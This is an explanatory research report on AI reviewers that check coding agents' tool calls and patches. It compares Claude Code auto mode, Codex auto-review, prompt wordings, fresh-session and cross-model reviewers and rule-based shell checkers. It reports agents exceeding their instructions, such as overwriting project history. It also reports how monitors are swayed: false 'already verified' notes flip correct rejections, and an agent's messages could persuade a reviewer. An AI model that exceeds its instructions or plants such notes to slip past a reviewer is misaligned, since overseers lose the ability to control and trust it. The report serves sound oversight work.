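Anthropic uses a similar reviewer in Claude Code, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it would block the call, it reviews the call again, this time reasoning before it decides. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With the second stage, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of the real cases. Because there were only 52 such cases, the true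 two-stage miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What it reads | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool results | User messages and tool calls |
| Sound calls rejected | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Flawed calls approved | 9.7% (synthetic cases) | 17% (52 real cases) |

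By these figures, neither reviewer is a rubber stamp. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. Of these testers, 86.4% approved the command, while the reviewing model approved 11% of the same commands. The testers' high approval rate makes it much more likely that the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users reflects rubber-stamping, which the 97% figure could not show on its own. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

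These rates do not apply to an agent that reviews its own call in the same conversation. The reviewed agent may run on the same model as the reviewer or on a different one, and neither reviewer sees the agent's hidden reasoning. The Codex reviewer can make its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a call. When Anthropic included those messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions.

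## Review instructions that make approval more or less automatic

Changing the review instructions can make the same model approve more or fewer of the same proposals. A lower approval rate is an improvement only if the extra rejections are mainly of flawed proposals, and many stricter prompts make a reviewer reject more sound proposals as well as more flawed ones.

### Confidence before, during and after a coding task

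Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well agents predict success on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. It could read and search the code but not run tests.

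The agent gave estimates before, during and after the attempt. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it read the record so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
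| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more on the successful ones, by 46 points compared with 38. A developer who stopped attempts whenever Claude lost confidence would therefore stop good ones at least as readily as bad ones.

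Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% to 61% when it saw the finished patch. The extra information may not be the only reason, because the instructions also changed. The prompt used during the attempt asked about signs of confusion, while the final prompt asked how likely the patch was to be correct.

Seeing the patch did not clearly help the agents tell successes from failures. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the attempt, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because the solution needed the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent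 put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

In a small comparison with 25 cases, GPT and Gemini both overestimated each other's patches as well as their own, so self-preference does not explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT had solved more of the tasks, so its patches may have been better.

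### Expected calibration error

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by grouping estimates of similar size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all estimates in the group × gap between average confidence and actual success).

Suppose a reviewer gives six patches a 90% chance of working and three of them work, a gap of 40 points. It gives four other patches a 30% chance and one works, a gap of 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten patches gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26, where zero is perfect calibration.

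A low ECE does not make a reviewer useful. Four of those ten patches work, so a reviewer that gave every patch a 40% chance of working would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Looking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different instruction for the final review, in which the agent's job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success. The last two columns show how far average confidence fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed.

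| Model | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% → 61% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% → 62% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% → 47% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models, but not for the same reason. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so the estimates became more realistic but no better at separating good patches from bad ones. A developer could get the same benefit without a new prompt by using Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT's standard estimates to 0.01.

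Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for the failing patches, as a reviewer's should, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

The instruction to look for bugs helped on one task, where a failing one-line patch added a missing field to a list. The standard reviewer gave the patch 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would still drop the field, and gave it 25%. In another case, the reviewer looking for bugs dismissed its own concerns as minor and gave a failing patch 85%.

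The bug search raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task and the average number of steps from 12.7 to 23.4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reading more code rather than from the suspicious wording. Comparing the bug search with a standard review of the same number of steps would separate the two effects.

If software approved every patch rated at 70% or more, the instruction would cut the false-approval rate from 72% to 45%. The software would probably also reject more working patches, since confidence in those fell too.

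### Checking for compliance or for violations

A smaller change of wording can have a similar effect. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a security weakness and 435 harmless counterparts. In one prompt, they told the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and in another, to identify potential violations.

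Asking the models for violations raised the rate at which they flagged vulnerable code by an average of 19.6 percentage points, and harmless code by 18.3 points. For GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false alarms rose more than correct detections.

This tradeoff is poor when most proposals are sound. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and 50 are flawed, the same changes would catch about 10 more flawed calls and reject about 174 more sound ones.

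Across all the wordings in the study, detections and false alarms rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.97. However, only about half of the code that the models flagged was vulnerable, the same share as in the whole set. The models could barely tell vulnerable code from the rest, so they had little ability for a better prompt to draw on. The prompts also limited explanations to ten words. The agents in the bug-search experiment could explore a whole code base, which may be why two of them seemed to improve.

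Detection was lower when the prompt mentioned delays than when it asked for compliance. When models were told that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays from false alarms, detection fell by an average of 25.4 points compared with a neutral prompt. A warning about the damage from a security breach changed detection by only 0.2 points, perhaps because models already associate a security review with that risk.

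### Yes or no, with or without reasons

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) compared three answer formats on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The model gave only a yes or no, a yes or no with an explanation, or a yes or no with an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected version. The table shows false-approval rates, then false-rejection rates, on the HumanEval tasks.

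| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |

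Asking for a fix lowered false approvals and raised false rejections for every model in the table. GPT-4o, for example, stopped approving faulty code but rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct code.

The model gave its verdict before its explanation, so the written reasoning could not have informed the verdict. The instructions must have shifted the verdict. Asking the model for a fix may lead it to assume that something needs fixing.

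Jin and Chen found 147 contradictions between Gemini's verdicts and its explanations. In 88% of them, Gemini answered yes while its explanation described a fault. Software that read only the yes-or-no field would approve that code.

Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections made a broad claim of faulty logic, often without a testable example, and 14% added a requirement that the task did not contain. Jin and Chen recommend that a reviewer cite the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete counterexample, but they did not test that instruction.

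### A third verdict and criteria written in advance

A reviewer with only two options has no way to mark work as mostly right. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge records of agents using websites and desktop software. With the labels "success" and "failure", the judge approved 64% of the failed web attempts. Adding a "partial success" label, which counted as a failure, lowered that rate to 53%, and the judge still approved 90% of the successful attempts. On desktop tasks, the false-approval rate fell only from 39% to 37%.

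Judges still approved too often across 28 scoring formats, so a better scale is at most a partial remedy. Andrade and colleagues got a larger improvement by having the judge describe what a good attempt would involve when it had seen only the task and the opening screen. The judge then evaluated the full attempt with that description available.

| Tasks and judge | False approvals | False rejections |
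|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 53% → 29% | 10% → 16% |
| Desktop tasks | 37% → 19% | 3% → 8% |
| Both, with GPT-5 as the judge | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% |

False approvals fell by much more than false rejections rose, so the judges became better at separating good attempts from bad ones. Some of the new rejections were reasonable. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest item might buy the first search result without comparing prices. If that item happened to be the cheapest, the benchmark counted the attempt as a success, but the stricter judge rejected it because the agent had not compared prices.

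These judges mostly assessed attempts by other models. An agent that has already chosen a plan might write criteria to suit it, so the result may be weaker in self-review.

### Prompts that suggest the work is already correct

Review prompts often include earlier opinions, such as an agent's own report that everything works. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such opinions sway judges that can inspect files, query databases and run code. They added a false note saying a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found it met every requirement.

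The test covered flawed work that a judge had correctly rejected without the note. With the note, the share that judges approved ranged from 5% on terminal tasks to 36% on software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 12% of its correct rejections to approvals, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 25%, and Qwen3-235B changed 28%.

In one example, an agent had to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees but built its own table of 12 invented ones. Without the note, the judge compared this table with the database and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95.

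On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note that the work was incomplete overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it was complete, so the judges were not simply inclined to approve.

Both the wording and the content of a note matter. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 notes about possible errors. Of the error types it had not reported before, it reported 65% when the note asserted that the work contained them and 22% when the note said that they should be verified. Asking a reviewer to verify a possible error is therefore less likely to decide the verdict than asserting that the error exists. The experiment did not compare the two wordings for claims of success.

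A note had about half as much effect when it appeared in the record of the agent's work as when it appeared in the judge's instructions. A developer who copies an agent's claim that "all checks passed" into the review instructions may therefore give it more weight than it would have in the record.

Not every model follows such hints. In the security study by Shahriar and colleagues, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe lowered its detection rate by 12 points. The same statement had almost no effect on GPT 5.2. The milder statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks lowered Claude's rate by only 2.3 points.

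### Required evidence

Requiring evidence for approval did little to counter these misleading notes. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to list the task's requirements, cite a specific observation for each, and pass the work only if every requirement had support. The share of correct verdicts that a misleading note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. They cut the share to 5% with a single line warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence.

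In 67% to 75% of the cases where a note misled a Claude judge, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note.

The warning also made correct notes less helpful. They fixed 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts without the warning and 12% with it. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other hints.

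This experiment did not measure whether requiring evidence reduces false approvals when nobody has misled the reviewer. In Blocksworld, telling the critic to check the preconditions of every action did reduce false approvals, but the rules there specify exactly what the critic has to check.

### Splitting one judgment into five

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested a remedy for favouritism rather than for leniency in general. The judge chose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of making one overall choice. The answer that won on at least three of the five criteria won the comparison.

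The study measured 20 models and tried the remedy on four with a strong self-preference: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models. Their self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so if the average is a simple mean, the other three averaged a drop of only about 19%. The judges remained about as good as before at recognising clearly better answers. Asking for reasoning before an overall verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

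The paper describes its baseline judge as picking an answer with a single letter in one passage and as scoring each answer separately on the same five qualities in another. The baseline figures match those from the single-letter test. If the baseline judge had already scored the five qualities, the gain would come from comparing the answers directly, not from splitting the judgment.

A majority vote is also a poor rule for approving an action. A command to delete "old_test_env" could be relevant, logical, detailed and clear, and so pass by four votes to one, but still follow a junction into live data. A reviewer of tool calls would need to reject any proposal that failed on an essential point, a rule this study did not test.

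### Two prompts for one deletion

The following invented prompts ask for a review of the same deletion. Neither states who proposed it, since authorship labels have effects of their own. The weak version is:

> The proposed command deletes "old_test_env". An earlier check found the folder safe to remove. Please confirm that the command is correct so that work can continue without delay. Answer yes or no.

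The stronger version has two parts. The reviewer answers the first part before it sees the command:

> The task is to rebuild this project's test environment. What must be true before a folder can safely be deleted?

> Here is the proposed command. Look for ways it could destroy data outside the test environment or break a condition on your list. For each condition, quote the tool result that shows it holds. Earlier statements that the folder is safe may be wrong. Answer "approve", "inspect first" or "reject". If you reject the command, name the condition that fails.

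The agent's earlier list of folders does not show which are junctions, so a reviewer that followed the stronger prompt would find no result to quote and should answer "inspect first".

| Change from the weak prompt | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the claim of an earlier check | Yes, on agents' finished work and on code | Fewer false approvals for most models |
| Removes the mention of delay | Yes, on code | Better detection, but more false alarms |
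| Asks for problems instead of confirmation | Yes, on patches and code | Fewer false approvals, more false rejections, and possibly better separation in some models |
| Asks for conditions before showing the command | Yes, on finished web and desktop tasks | Better separation |
| Adds a third verdict | Yes, but with "partial success" as the third label | Somewhat fewer false approvals |
| Warns that earlier statements may be wrong | Yes, against misleading notes | Far fewer overturned verdicts, but also fewer useful corrections |
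| Requires a quoted tool result | Only against misleading notes | Little effect |
| Lets the reviewer ask for an inspection | No | Unknown |
| Requires a named reason for rejection | No | Unknown |

None of these experiments had an agent review its own tool call before execution, and none tested the changes together. Some of the changes could work against each other. For example, telling the reviewer to search for problems tends to increase false rejections, while requiring it to name a condition might reduce them.

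## Fresh sessions, other models and rule-based checks as reviewers

Besides changing the instructions, a developer can change the reviewer. The reviewer can be the same model in a new conversation, a different model, or a program that applies fixed rules. These reviewers differ in how much information they have about the task and in which mistakes they are likely to share with the agent.

### The same model in a new session

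Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 finds more errors in its own work when it reviews that work outside the conversation that produced it. The model wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Each of these 30 artifacts then received five planted errors, 150 in total.

The study compared four kinds of review and ran each three times. Precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. The F1 score combines them:

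F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The table shows averages over individual reviews, so the last column does not follow exactly from the other two.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session (Cross-Context Review) | Only the artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
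| New session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not reliably better than a single self-review in the same session (p = 0.26).

An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over a single self-review, based on only the first run. The new session scored 37.2% in that run and the self-review 25.7%, but in the second run the self-review scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later excluded the third self-review run, unable to confirm that its fault descriptions were unedited model output. A script had written the result files, and 92% of the descriptions appeared in it word for word. That run had the lowest self-review score, 19.4%, and including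 it would have made the new session's average advantage over all three runs significant (p = 0.043). The evidence for an advantage beyond the first run therefore depends on a run of uncertain origin.

Even the comparison with a second review may be unfair. According to Song's follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the planned instruction for the second review asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. That review listed 5.5 faults per artifact, about as many as a single review, so Song apparently scored the second list on its own. If so, any error that the model reported only in the first review counted as a miss.

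Many of the reviews in new sessions were in English, but the scoring program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the new sessions too low.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are a weak test of whether a model is blind to its own mistakes. In one artifact, a function for counting working days treated Saturday as a working day. The model had written the function without this error, then deliberately added it in a separate session. A model that believed Saturday was a working day would have made the error when it first wrote the function.

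The scoring could also penalize reviewers for finding natural errors, because any reported fault that did not match a planted error counted as a false alarm, even if it was real. Self-review tends to miss natural errors. Tsui's models left most of theirs uncorrected wherever the errors appeared, so a new session may help less with them.

Some evidence on natural errors comes from OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes code and reviews it as a separate task. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, so it was not approving everything. Code revisions followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

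The reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation for reasoning. This could mean that the reviewer shares some of Codex's blind spots, or that Codex's remaining bugs were harder to find. The test may also understate the problem, because the known bugs came from an earlier reviewing model's comments, which people had confirmed. A bug that both generations of reviewer overlooked would not be in the test.

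### What a new session leaves out

A new session removes the agent's earlier reasoning, but it also removes the facts needed to judge the proposal unless the software supplies them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured this loss by changing only the information given to judge models. In one example, a system retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house and answered that the cost could not be estimated from them. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but when it was also given the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

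On one benchmark, judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so chance is 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability did not make up for the missing source.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make the work worse. In a test of instruction following, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements at first, 70% after it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when it was told to revise without any feedback. In a smaller exploratory test, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, and its feedback was nearly as harmful. An agent's reviewer is in the same position if it sees the user's messages but not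 the policy in the system prompt.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Song's, in which the new session scored lower when it included the original request. That difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057), and many of the planted errors, such as contradictions or faulty code, were visible in the artifact itself. Errors in a tool call can often be found only by comparing the call with something else, such as a booking record or the real location of a folder.

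However, a reviewer can work with only part of the context. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall achieved with the full source. In Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's reviewer that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore added the users' messages but still left out tool results and the agent's own explanations. As a result, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found an identifier in a search result or invented it.

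Later versions give the reviewer selected facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After Anthropic added such facts and new rules on handling data, the reviewer's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the folder example, the useful fact would be a list of the junctions inside "old_test_env", which software can supply without including the agent's argument that the folder is safe.

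### A reviewer from another model family

When an AI product reviews AI-written code on GitHub, it is usually reviewing its own. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 proposed code changes that one AI product had written and at least one had reviewed. The same product reviewed 208,145 of them and a different product reviewed 45,269, including some that received both kinds of review. One product can run several models, so these figures do not show how often a model reviewed its own code.

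A pilot by Tanveer, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, compared reviewers on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each problem, and every reviewer judged the same solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and could revise its answer once. The reviewers were Gemini in a separate call, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

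| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 (85%) | 18 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 (56%) | 1 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 (4%) | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The improvement was significant with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer (p = 0.0005) but not with self-review (p = 0.146). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two reviewers (p = 0.238), but they clearly differed in what they rejected. Wrong answers made up 96% of the rejections by gpt-oss-20b, compared with 69% for self-review.

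Self-review was not lenient in Tanveer's pilot. The review ran in a separate call, so the solution did not appear in the reviewer's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found leniency. Tanveer did not test review in the same conversation, so the pilot cannot show whether the separate call explains the lack of leniency.

Self-review may also have been stricter rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It rejected 85% of wrong answers and 35% of correct ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap for gpt-oss-20b was similar at 54 points, as it rejected 56% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones. A less demanding instruction might have reduced self-review's false rejections, but it would probably have let more errors through.

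The figures for gpt-oss-20b are uncertain because a usage limit cut off 16 of its 100 reviews, and the experiment counted these as approvals. The model may have caught more errors than the table shows, but it may also have rejected more correct answers. Its false-rejection rate would be 33% if all 16 were rejections of correct answers. That is very unlikely, but the true rate could be well above 2%.

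The pilot also cannot separate the effect of model family from that of ability. The reviewer from OpenAI may have been better at these problems or have reasoned for longer. Using it added 2,844 tokens per problem, compared with 1,539 for self-review. Llama also came from a different family but rubber-stamped the answers, approving 96% of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones.

### When the author ignores the reviewer

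Self-review did little damage in the pilot mainly because Gemini ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections. In one of the other three cases, the reviewer used an irrelevant theorem about circles to argue that the correct answer, 17, was too high, and Gemini changed it to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18 answers and got them all wrong, its final accuracy would have fallen from 58% to 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no review.

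In the mathematics pilot, Gemini could repeat its original answer and have it stand. A system that blocks rejected tool calls removes this protection against false rejections. An agent that repeats a blocked call may be blocked again, so a false rejection can prevent it from completing a legitimate task. If the agent tries another approach instead, that approach may be worse.

### Larger studies of model families

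Tanveer's result covers one author model and 100 problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* used 37 models and nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to science questions. Its main measure is

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer approves 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 approved answers are right, or 82%, which is 22 points higher than the 60% for all answers.

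Gains were largest on average when the reviewer came from another model family, and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-review, possibly because they had already checked their work. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

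Verifier gain has two limitations as a guide to choosing a reviewer for an agent. It is calculated as if the author could keep trying until the reviewer approves an answer, so it doesn't penalise false rejections. A reviewer that approved only 27 of the 60 correct answers and 6 of the 40 wrong ones would have the same gain of 22 points. The comparison between families may also favour outside reviewers, because a strong model's own answers contain fewer errors than the average answer from other families, and the remaining errors are probably harder to find.

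*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some support to that concern. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the steps of their own and one another's mathematics solutions. All three found errors more easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of them at this task. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's difficulty with its own work may not reflect a blind spot specific to itself. Claude marked nearly every step as correct, whichever model had written it.

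Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same one. A developer choosing an outside reviewer therefore has to measure how often it approves their agent's mistakes.

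### Adding a second reviewer

In the follow-up study, Song gave the same 30 artifacts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only the artifact to read, they had F1 scores of 32.1%, 29.0% and 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session. None of these differences was significant.

The models found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% (p = 0.006). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

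This does not prove that the improvement came from mixing models. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82 errors, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76. That difference was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also ran the comparison on an existing collection of real errors by GPT-4 and Llama 2. A mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the model that had made them, which is no clear difference.

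The combined totals also leave out false alarms. If a call needs approval from both reviewers, a mistaken rejection by either one blocks it. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to reflect gaps in their knowledge, and in most of those, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. An outside reviewer could wrongly reject an agent's call to a recently released tool for this reason.

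### Rule-based checks

A program can check some properties of a tool call without using a model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built such a checker for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. It asks three questions before a command runs:

1. Does the command follow the shell's grammar?
2. Is the program it names installed?
3. Does that program accept the options in the command?

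The test set contained 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones for 482 programs. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks on grammar and program names caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the check on options, because the checker had missed some options listed in the programs' help pages. When Althoubi had the checker skip the most ambiguous type of option, it wrongly flagged only 7.0% of the valid commands and still caught 95.8% of the invalid ones.

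The detection rate depends on the mix of errors. The test set had equal numbers of commands with bad grammar, missing programs, invalid long options and invalid short options. The checker caught all of the first two types and 91.6% of each of the others, for an overall rate of 95.8%. Real agents may make these errors in very different proportions. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so this test could not measure how many real errors the checker would catch.

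Code edits can go wrong without producing an error message. Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but another change has since moved everything down by one line. The software will then replace the wrong lines and report success. In Althoubi's tests, such shifts silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of cases. An edit that quotes the code to be replaced is safer, because the software can reject it if the quoted text no longer matches. A checker that rejected all unclear matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of edits to altered files, compared with 98% for looser matching.

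These checks test whether the software can carry out an action as written, not whether the action is a good idea. A command to delete "old_test_env" can have valid syntax, name an installed program and use only real options, and still destroy the live data that a junction in the folder points to. A developer could add a rule against deleting any folder that contains a junction, but would have to foresee that danger.

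Overly broad rules can also amount to rubber-stamping. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed anything run through a general-purpose program such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. Claude Code's automatic review mode suspends these broad rules. It keeps narrower ones, along with built-in rules that let the agent read files and edit project files without review, so only the remaining calls go to the reviewing model.

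### Cost, context and false rejections

The figures in this table come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. For the artifact reviews, the last column is the share of reported faults that matched no planted error, not a false-rejection rate.

| Reviewer | Cost | Context it lacks | False alarms or rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | Has to process the whole conversation, often over 50,000 tokens | None | 74% of reported faults (Song) |
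| Same model, new session | About 5,000 tokens for an artifact (Song); 1,539 extra tokens per mathematics problem (Tanveer) | Anything the software does not supply | 69% of reported faults (Song); 35% of correct answers (Tanveer) |
| Another model family | 2,844 extra tokens per mathematics problem (Tanveer) | The same, and possibly knowledge of recent tools | 2% of correct answers, possibly more (Tanveer) |
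| Rule-based check of commands | Typically 2.55 milliseconds and no model call (Althoubi) | The purpose of the action and most of its consequences | 0% for grammar and program names; 7–10% with options |

A review in the same session can still take little computation if the software reuses what it has already computed. A new session can take less computation if the proposal is short, but the saving shrinks as the developer adds the policy, tool results and other facts.

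The effect of a false rejection depends on what the software does next. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three rejections in a row or 20 in one session. A reviewer that wrongly rejected 35% of sound calls would reach 20 rejections after about 57 sound calls. At a rate of 2%, it would reach 20 after about 1,000, and at the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for its own reviewer, after about 5,000.
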